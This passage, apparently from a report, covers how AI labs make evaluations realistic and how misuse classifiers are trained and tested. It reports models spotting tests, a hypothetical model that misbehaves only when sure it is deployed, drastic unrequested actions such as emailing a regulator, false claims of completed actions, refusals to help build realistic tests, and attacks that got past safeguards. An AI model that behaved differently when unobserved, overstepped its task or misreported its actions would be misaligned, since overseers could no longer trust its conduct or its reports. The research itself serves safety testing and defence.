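Another limitation is that GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations. In 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 said it was being evaluated, compared with 2.2 in real use. This suggests that the older model's replies did not make it much more suspicious. But if the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, the first figure represents only about five cases, and neither figure includes cases where the model was aware of being evaluated but did not say so.

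### Imitating a coding agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and the results depend on files and online services that have since changed. A team often can't reconstruct all those files and services. The team also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might leak data or cause the damage that the test should predict.

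Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, chosen at random from sessions for which they had the complete code. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- The original session. If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which often provoke misbehaviour.
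- A copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands on this copy if they do not need the network or other outside systems.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what real responses look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up information without changing anything.

The team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the same session with two different endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. When the simulation had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Each kind of help improved realism by itself, and the improvements appeared to add up.

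This is a harder test than asking a detector about one conversation. GPT-5.4 had written the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so the judge could have used differences between the models as clues. But GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator, so it may have overlooked faults typical of its own writing. Over eight rounds, the team tested the simulator's instructions against this judge and improved both, so a different judge might find clues that this one missed.

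The simulator is also likely to be less accurate when the new model does something the old one didn't, which is when accuracy matters most. While the new model repeats the old one's steps, the simulator can copy the right responses from the original session, but it has much less to copy if the new model tries, for example, to reach a server that the old one never contacted. A high average score could hide poor realism in those sessions.

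A team can also check whether the simulated tools change the model's behaviour by replaying the model's real sessions with the same model. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates in the replays were only just within the margin of error of the real rates.

### The UK institute's copy of Claude Code

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers used Petri, in which one language model plays both the user and the tools for the model under test. Petri's invented tools and responses often looked fake, so the researchers recorded the requests that Claude Code sends and built a close copy of its instructions and tools.

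They also separated two reasons why a model might suspect a test. The environment may look wrong, for example because a tool returns an implausible result, or the task itself may be suspicious, such as a request to change how another AI model behaves. To isolate the effect of the environment, they took records of the institute's use of Claude Code, summarised each task and had their system run it again.

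On these everyday tasks, the models could barely tell the copies from the real sessions. When comparing one of each, most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new system's tests more realistic than ordinary Petri tests in 74% of comparisons.

The sabotage tests were still easy to recognise, and the models often explained that the situations were more sensitive than those in the real sessions. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be partly unavoidable, because the most worrying risks involve tasks that models probably do not yet do in real use. If a company later gives its models such tasks, the models might be just as suspicious in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to their behaviour. That argument no longer holds if the model sees clear signs in real use that the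 task is genuine.

Without prompting, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning and 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its reasoning, so its result is not comparable with the Claude figures.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people read a sample of them and judged every case in the sample to be a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

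Models may also refuse to help make tests more realistic. When one of the institute's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake tests for real use, it refused until the researcher explained why the work mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

### Improving each step of an invented test

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two further ways to make Petri tests more realistic. The first, critique refinement, spends more computing power on each message or tool response that Petri invents:

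1. The model running the test drafts its next message or tool response.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises anything that looks artificial, and the model running the test writes a new draft.
3. Another copy of the tested model compares the two drafts and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
4. In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of criticism, and the winners then compete in a knockout.

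The second method, called DISH, runs the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, rather than an imitation like the UK institute's. Petri controls the model's inputs.

The researchers then asked the tested model to compare each finished test with a real conversation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model ranked the test as more realistic. As before, 50% means that it could not tell them apart.

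| Tested model | Petri, general tests | With critique refinement | Petri, coding tests | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement and DISH both helped, but all four models still usually recognised the real conversation. Even after critique refinement, Opus 4.8 recognised it in 93% of comparisons. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and DISH did not reduce stated awareness. In the coding tests, combining DISH with a version of critique refinement worked better than either alone, though it raised GPT-5.5's figure only to 9%.

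The invented tasks in these comparisons were mostly high-stakes, while the real ones were ordinary, so the task itself may have identified some of the tests. To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues started new tests from the first user message of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each test with the original session. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still judged the test more realistic less than 20% of the time.

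That result is much weaker than the UK institute's, although the two studies used different models and comparisons. It is also far below the 49.5% for OpenAI's simulated tools. OpenAI kept the real session up to its last user message and generated only what followed, using the original ending as a guide, whereas Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the first message and generated everything after it. Keeping more of a real conversation leaves less for the model to find suspicious.

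Few real conversations give a model an opportunity for serious sabotage, which limits what replaying them can test. A method called LURE tries to combine realism with such an opportunity by replaying a real agent session and adding a test request at the end. Igor Ivanov, one of its developers, claims that its tests are indistinguishable from production data. Ahlqvist and colleagues more cautiously describe them as approaching the realism of genuine conversations.

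### How realism changes what a test finds

Making a test more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a test followed its original instructions, the score for GPT-5.5's tests fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with critique refinement. The other models' tests strayed less from their instructions. When criticizing tests, GPT-5.5 took their purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved when the researchers looked only at tests that had stayed close to their instructions.

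The extra computing power could instead be used for longer tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the limit from 30 turns to 235 and let Petri go back and try other approaches. This uncovered more worrying behaviour but made the tests less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempts beat the real conversation in only 18% of comparisons, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same tests. Longer tests are therefore better for finding as many faults as possible, and more realistic ones are better if the team suspects that the model behaves differently in tests.

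Realism also changed which faults appeared, so a team that used only ordinary Petri tests would have worried about the wrong behaviour in each model. In those tests, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The realistic tests did not put it in such extreme situations, and it raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 had refused obvious requests for harm but sometimes complied when the harm was part of routine work. In the realistic tests, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not.

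A lower rate of misbehaviour in a realistic test is therefore hard to interpret. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a project that tests Google's Gemini agents for sabotage. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured sabotage to nearly zero. The earlier tests may have provoked sabotage that would rarely happen in real use. The later tests may also have removed the agents' reason to sabotage.

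In critique refinement, copies of the tested model help design the test, so a model that was hiding something could steer the test away from it. The researchers saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but did not investigate further.

### A model that waits until it is sure

More realistic tests would not catch a model that behaves well by default and acts differently only when it is sure that the use is real. The essay *Deployment Awareness* presents this as a more serious problem than evaluation awareness. Such a model would only need to be sure that some real situations are real, even if it could not recognise any test. Companies cannot easily prevent this, because real users provide details that nobody could convincingly invent.

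According to the essay, realistic tests are still useful. The argument applies to a model that plans across many conversations and knows that it may fail to recognise a test. A badly behaved model that considers each conversation separately would reveal its bad behaviour whenever it mistook a test for real use, even if it recognised most tests.

Ivanov argues that it is acceptable for models to suspect a test during real use, as long as they cannot tell tests from real use. A model that always thinks someone may be testing it never becomes sure enough to act differently. This reasoning works if the model has that doubt in every situation, but a few exceptions would undermine it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give a possible exception, in which a model working where data retention is sensitive may conclude that nobody is likely to record its actions.

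Researchers could also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to look for this kind of planning. The essay describes this as a real but partial defence. Training that penalises visible planning may favour models that reach the same behaviour without it, and the evidence may be too ambiguous for a company to act on.

There is little sign of such behaviour so far. OpenAI examined samples of real traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The model did not show that it knew it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. But the search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could not rule out awareness they did not express.

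A company can also check behaviour directly by replaying a released model's own conversations. If the model misbehaves much more often in real use than in the replay, it may be telling the two apart, or the replay may be inaccurate in some other way. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking showed such a gap, and Williams and colleagues suspect that different software caused it. Running the replay on the same software that serves users would rule out that explanation. Even then, the comparison would reveal only misbehaviour that the grader recognises and that is common enough to appear in the sample.

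## When safeguards fit only the misuse already seen

When a company retrains a classifier on its own traffic, the classifier learns from the misuse that reviewers have found. It may still fail on misuse that they overlooked or that nobody has attempted yet. It can also generalize wrongly from the known cases, for example by treating a common phrase as a sign of abuse. Ordinary tests can miss these failures because teams often build the tests from the same cases.

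### Labels that arrive eight to one

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a month, including 1,000 cases of romance scams and 1,000 of fake invoices. Its classifier catches 80% of the scams and 10% of the invoices, and reviewers label everything it flags.

| | Romance scams | Fake invoices |
|---|---|---|
| True cases a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and labelled | 800 | 100 |
| Missed | 200 | 900 |
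| Expected in 100,000 random labels | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who counted the labels would conclude that scams were eight times as common as fake invoices. The next classifier would also have eight times as many scams to learn from, so it would probably remain better at catching scams than fake invoices.

These labels also make a poor test set. Reviewers labelled only what the current classifier flagged, so it caught all 900 labelled cases and its recall appears to be 100%, although its true recall is 45%. Suppose a new classifier catches 75% of scams and 60% of invoices, which gives it a true recall of 67.5%. It would miss at least 50 of the 800 labelled scams, so it would score at most about 94% on the test set and appear worse than the current classifier.

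Researchers have studied selective labelling mostly in other fields. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, which Lakkaraju and colleagues had examined in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that testing a model only on patients with known results can give a badly wrong estimate of how it will perform on everyone else. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the affected fields.

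A safety team is in a better position than a judge because someone can read an unflagged conversation until the company deletes it, whereas nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### How the imbalance can grow

Selective labelling gets worse when the labels also determine where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends officers where its records show the most crime. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

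If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and on chance. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every split equally likely, so one neighbourhood could easily get most of the patrols despite having no more crime than the other. Police who chose neighbourhoods at random would learn the true rates.

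Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where officers go. In the first example, the neighbourhood with the 10% rate has 47.6% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 46% of the patrols if residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, and about 38% if reports have only a tenth of the total weight.

A safety team would create a similar loop if it assigned reviewers according to last month's confirmed cases. User reports could weaken the loop, but the victim of a scam may never have used the model that wrote the messages. The effect on the classifier itself has a limit. Once the classifier catches every scam, it produces ten scam labels for every invoice label, and that ratio grows only if the classifier gets worse at catching invoices. But retraining on flagged cases alone may never correct the imbalance.

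### Labelling a random share

The most direct remedy is to label some conversations at random, whatever their scores, as OpenAI did through one of its three routes in 2022. When harm is rare, this takes a lot of labeling to find a few cases. In the example, labeling 100,000 random conversations would turn up about ten scams and ten invoices, and would take almost 1,700 hours at one minute per label. Twenty cases are too few to train a good classifier, but they would show that the true ratio was far from eight to one.

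The team can find missed cases with fewer labels by sampling just below the threshold. Suppose half of the 900 missed invoices are among the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations that the classifier did not flag. Labelling 5,000 of these conversations at random would find about 22 of the invoices. The other 450 invoices have lower scores, and only the fully random labels could find them.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard statistical corrections, which could be used instead of more labelling, often fail on this problem. One common correction would count each labelled invoice eight times to make up for the missing ones. That helps if the labelled invoices resemble the rest. But if the classifier catches only invoices in English, giving them extra weight won't help it recognise invoices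 in other languages.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between decision-makers, since a case that one person leaves unlabelled might have been labelled by another. A safety team could similarly review conversations flagged by any of several classifiers. Anthropic's probe and its larger classifier would suit this approach because they tend to make different mistakes. But the paper calls the assumptions needed to calculate exact error rates this way too strong, and reviewers would still never see a conversation that every classifier missed.

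### When a classifier learns the wrong clue

A classifier trained on correct labels may still rely on the wrong feature of the text, a problem called shortcut learning. Markov and colleagues noticed that their 2022 moderation model could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. A classifier that labeled every text with the phrase as hateful would have been right on 81% of those examples.

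The remedy is to add contrasting examples. If the team added 13 harmless sentences, such as news reports about a law that affects all immigrants, the phrase would appear equally often in hateful and harmless text. The classifier would then have to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. OpenAI's templates about groups and objects, described earlier, worked this way.

To find other shortcuts, the OpenAI team used software that removed pieces of a flagged text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from about 722 characters to 16, leaving mainly the words that had triggered the flag. The team estimated that about 97% of these fragments were truly unsafe. When people read the other 3%, they found that punctuation was affecting scores and that the classifier had memorised some training examples.

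The 97% may be too high, because the team checked the fragments partly against other companies' moderation tools and a list of keywords. If another company's tool also treated a group's name as a sign of hate, the mistake would be counted as correct. The team could check more safely by running the same software on live flags, sorting them by the words that remain, and having people read some full conversations from each set. If 45 of 50 conversations flagged because of the same phrase are harmless, the team knows which contrasting examples to collect.

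### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Shortcuts can also come from how a team assembles its data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning that text formatted like business email was harmless, without learning what an attack looks like.

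Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, first tested the probes in the usual way, on examples from the datasets used to train them. A probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. He then removed one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The figure fell to 91.2%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

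Part of the fall may come from combining scores from many separately trained probes, because a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by about 1 to 25 points. The gap was larger than average on a set of datasets containing both malicious and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets do not explain all of it.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin split the model's internal activations into separate features and measured how much the probe relied on each one. He also checked whether that reliance remained when a dataset was left out. If a feature's weight fell from 2.0 to 0.1 without the business emails, only 5% of its weight would remain, which suggests that it mainly helped the probe recognise those emails. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts.

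Several standard fixes, including adversarial training and giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap. OpenAI did succeed with domain adversarial training, but it trained its classifier with 100,000 unlabelled examples of the traffic the classifier would have to handle, whereas Fomin's probes were trained without any examples from the held-out dataset. Unlabelled traffic can help a classifier adapt to text that already exists, but a team can't collect examples of misuse that hasn't happened yet.

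### Tests that mix past and future

A random split between training and test data also mixes old cases with new ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how this affects classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The table gives F1 scores for two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
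|---|---|---|
| All three years mixed, with 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, with 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same dates, but 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Malware comes in families of closely related apps. When the researchers mixed all three years, the classifiers had usually trained on at least one member of each family in the test. In real use, they would have to recognise new families. The classifiers also had more training data in the mixed test, so the difference in dates may not explain the whole fall in performance.

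The last row shows that testing with an unrealistic share of malware can hide the problem. MaMaDroid was trained only on data from before the test, yet it scored 0.96 when malware made up 90% of the test. With the same training, it scored 0.30 when malware made up only 10%.

Better testing also changed which classifier looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original papers, up to 0.99, but the lowest average over the two test years. A deep-learning classifier had the highest average, 0.64, although DREBIN beat it in the first few months. A team that retrained every month might therefore have chosen DREBIN, while one that could not retrain would have done better with deep learning.

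Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules, which a team can adapt to conversations:

1. **Train only on the past.** Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. **Take harmful and harmless examples from the same period.** If the harmful conversations are from 2024 and the harmless ones from 2026, a classifier may learn to recognise references to recent events.
3. **Test with a realistic share of harm.** A set that is half harmful makes precision look far better than it will be.

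The third rule is hard to follow literally when only 0.017% of prompts are harmful. The team can instead measure recall on a set of harmful conversations and the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and use both to calculate precision at the real base rate. The illustrative classifier described earlier, which had 13% precision on threatening hate, would have 99.9% precision on a test set in which half the prompts were harmful.

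The performance drops in *TESSERACT* may not be the same size for language models, which have already learned a lot about language before anyone trains them to detect misuse. But a jailbreak that spreads from user to user would create the same problem as a malware family if variants of it appeared in both the training and the test data.

### Splitting by user and by type of misuse

Splitting training and test data by date alone isn't enough, because the same people may appear on both sides. Suppose an account sends 40 versions of one request and the team randomly puts 80% of conversations in the training set. The chance that at least one version lands in the test set is about 99.99%. The team should put all of an account's conversations on the same side, and it has to do this before it removes the links between conversations and accounts.

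The team can also leave one type of misuse out of training and test the classifier on it. If recall is 95% on familiar types and 50% on the missing one, the lower figure is a better guide to how the classifier will handle new types of misuse. The team should repeat this with several types, because a missing type is easier to detect when it resembles those in training. The test requires extra computing power, but the team can still train the final classifier on every type.

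Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people the company had asked to attack its models. The training data included no work from these red-teamers, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a person's habits. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks.

The team also used these exchanges to choose how to combine the probe with a larger classifier. The combined score is somewhat optimistic because the team picked the weights that worked best on those attacks. The effect is probably small, since equal weights worked almost as well.

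A fixed set of attacks can't show how attackers will respond to a particular defence. In Anthropic's paid programme, no red-teamer found a single method that made the earlier two-stage system answer all the target questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find methods that worked across the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Harms too rare to appear in the logs

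Splitting the data differently won't help if the data contains no examples of the harm. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the team would need to sample about 30 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and its grader would still have to detect it.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which here means sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, but this can give unstable estimates. Suppose a classifier sorts 10 million conversations into 100,000 risky ones and 9.9 million ordinary ones, and people label 5,000 from each group. Each label then represents 20 conversations in the risky group and 1,980 in the ordinary group.

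If reviewers find 50 harmful conversations in the risky group and none in the ordinary group, the estimated total is 1,000. Finding one in the ordinary group would raise the estimate to 2,980. Even if they find none there, they could still have missed almost 6,000. Stratified sampling is useful for fairly rare harms that the classifier can partly recognise. But it can't prove that an extremely rare harm is absent, and it may miss failures that depend on a new model's abilities.

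For the most serious harms, a team can start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what help they would need. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this for their 2025 system. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need accurate, detailed answers to most of their questions, so they focused on preventing any one method from getting a model to answer nearly all such questions.

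They also estimated how much protection the safeguards would give if they only partly succeeded. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process would then be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. A method that works on one question may well work on the next, and an attacker might find the missing answers elsewhere.

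### Training from written rules

A threat model can also supply training examples for misuse that nobody has seen. Sharma, Tong and colleagues started with a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Theirs allowed explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They then produced training data as follows:

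1. A language model without safety training writes requests covering every category on the list, together with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model removes any requests or replies that turned out to be refusals.
3. Software rewrites the remaining examples in other languages and styles, including ways that people have used to disguise requests.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
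5. The team adds harmless prompts and replies from contractors and trains the classifiers on everything.

The researchers used no production conversations for the harmless examples. To cover a new danger, they could change the rules and generate new data without waiting for someone to attempt it. Listing permitted content was as important as listing forbidden content because it helped keep the classifiers from refusing too much.

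One test of Claude's safety classifiers used 5,681 attempts to get answers about chemical weapons, made with techniques kept out of the training data. Claude refused 14% of the attempts by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers could recognise familiar questions in unfamiliar forms. But all the attempts concerned the same ten questions, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a danger that their rules didn't cover.

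An earlier prototype gave strong protection but refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a method that worked on all ten questions. The later version, which had more rules about harmless content and better-chosen thresholds, refused far less traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that including "data more representative of production traffic" could improve future classifiers, even though their 2026 system already refused very little traffic. A team could use written rules to generate examples of grave misuse and, where users permit it, take harmless conversations from real traffic, which contains plenty of them even when the misuse has never occurred.

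### When a few past examples are enough

The case for learning from past misuse is strong because much misuse repeats. The networks Anthropic found with Clio used the same or similar prompts across many accounts. Once a team identifies such a prompt, it can block the next account that uses it.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a classifier could learn to detect a jailbreaking strategy from a single example. They took six strategies and assumed that the company had noticed one successful use of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts.

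The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unfamiliar variants of the same strategies, averaged across three protected models. If 1,000 attacks of each sort would have succeeded before the update, about four of the familiar ones and 64 of the unfamiliar ones would still succeed. Much of the improvement came from the invented variations. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier trained on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the variations.

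The unfamiliar attacks were variants of strategies the classifier had seen, so the experiment did not test a wholly new strategy. Another method in the study, which had a language model write text-matching rules, also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its advantage on unfamiliar ones. A team that blocks the exact wording of past misuse should expect the same problem.

The best method only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers measured this on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that this overlap may partly explain the result, so users with different habits might see more mistaken refusals.

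Later evidence, such as the gains from daily retraining at Google, supports the approach for recurring misuse. But Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Fomin, got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Peng and colleagues had also warned that attackers who knew how a rapid-response system worked might design attacks to evade it.

More examples may not stop an attack that exploits the design of the safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues found two new classes of attack that could get past Anthropic's 2025 system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. They replaced both with a single classifier that read the whole exchange. Serious vulnerabilities fell from about 19 to 9 per million attempts, although the second figure is based on only two vulnerabilities.

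Rapid response also requires the company to notice the first case and have time to act on it. If people use a new method 100 times a day, reviewers take three days to find it, and retraining takes one more, about 400 attempts would occur before the update. The company might accept that for spam, but not if a single reply could help someone cause mass casualties. A type of misuse that the classifier rarely flags might go unnoticed for months, which is another reason to keep labelling a random share of traffic.

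### Harmless users who resemble past abusers

Past abusers usually have things in common besides their abuse, which may include a profession, a language or a way of phrasing requests. A classifier trained on their conversations may learn to flag anyone who shares one of these traits.

Suppose the members of a fraud ring all posed as import agents and asked for letters to suppliers. Real import agents have 20,000 similar conversations a month. If retraining raises the false positive rate for these conversations from 0.1% to 2%, mistaken flags rise from 20 to 400 a month. As in the earlier chemistry example, the overall rate would barely change, so the team has to measure the rate for import agents separately.

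Extra reviews can make the bias worse. Suppose 0.1% of conversations break the rules among both import agents and accountants, but the team reviews 9,000 conversations from import agents and 1,000 from accountants. It should expect nine violations among the import agents and one among the accountants. If the team compared those counts, it might watch import agents even more closely, as in the policing model. Dividing each count by the number of conversations reviewed would correct the comparison, if the team chose the conversations at random within each group.

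OpenAI's moderation model had similar biases. Markov and colleagues reported that it might give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay" and higher sexual-content scores to text containing "her". Their contrasting examples reduced such biases but did not eliminate them. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the model in those languages.

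People who use AI models for science can face the same problem. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic's second stage can override the probe, which protects some of these users, but a company that relied on a probe alone would block more of their requests.

A team can test whether a safeguard fits only the misuse already seen by using harmless conversations that closely resemble abuse. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) evaluates prompt injection detectors on one such set, NotInject, whose harmless prompts contain words that often appear in attacks. A team could build a similar set from its own confirmed false positives and retrain on separate examples of the same kind.

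Users who appeal a block can supply some of these examples. But appeals are another form of selective labelling, because many people reword their request or leave instead of complaining. So the team also needs to review a random sample of all its flags, disputed or not.
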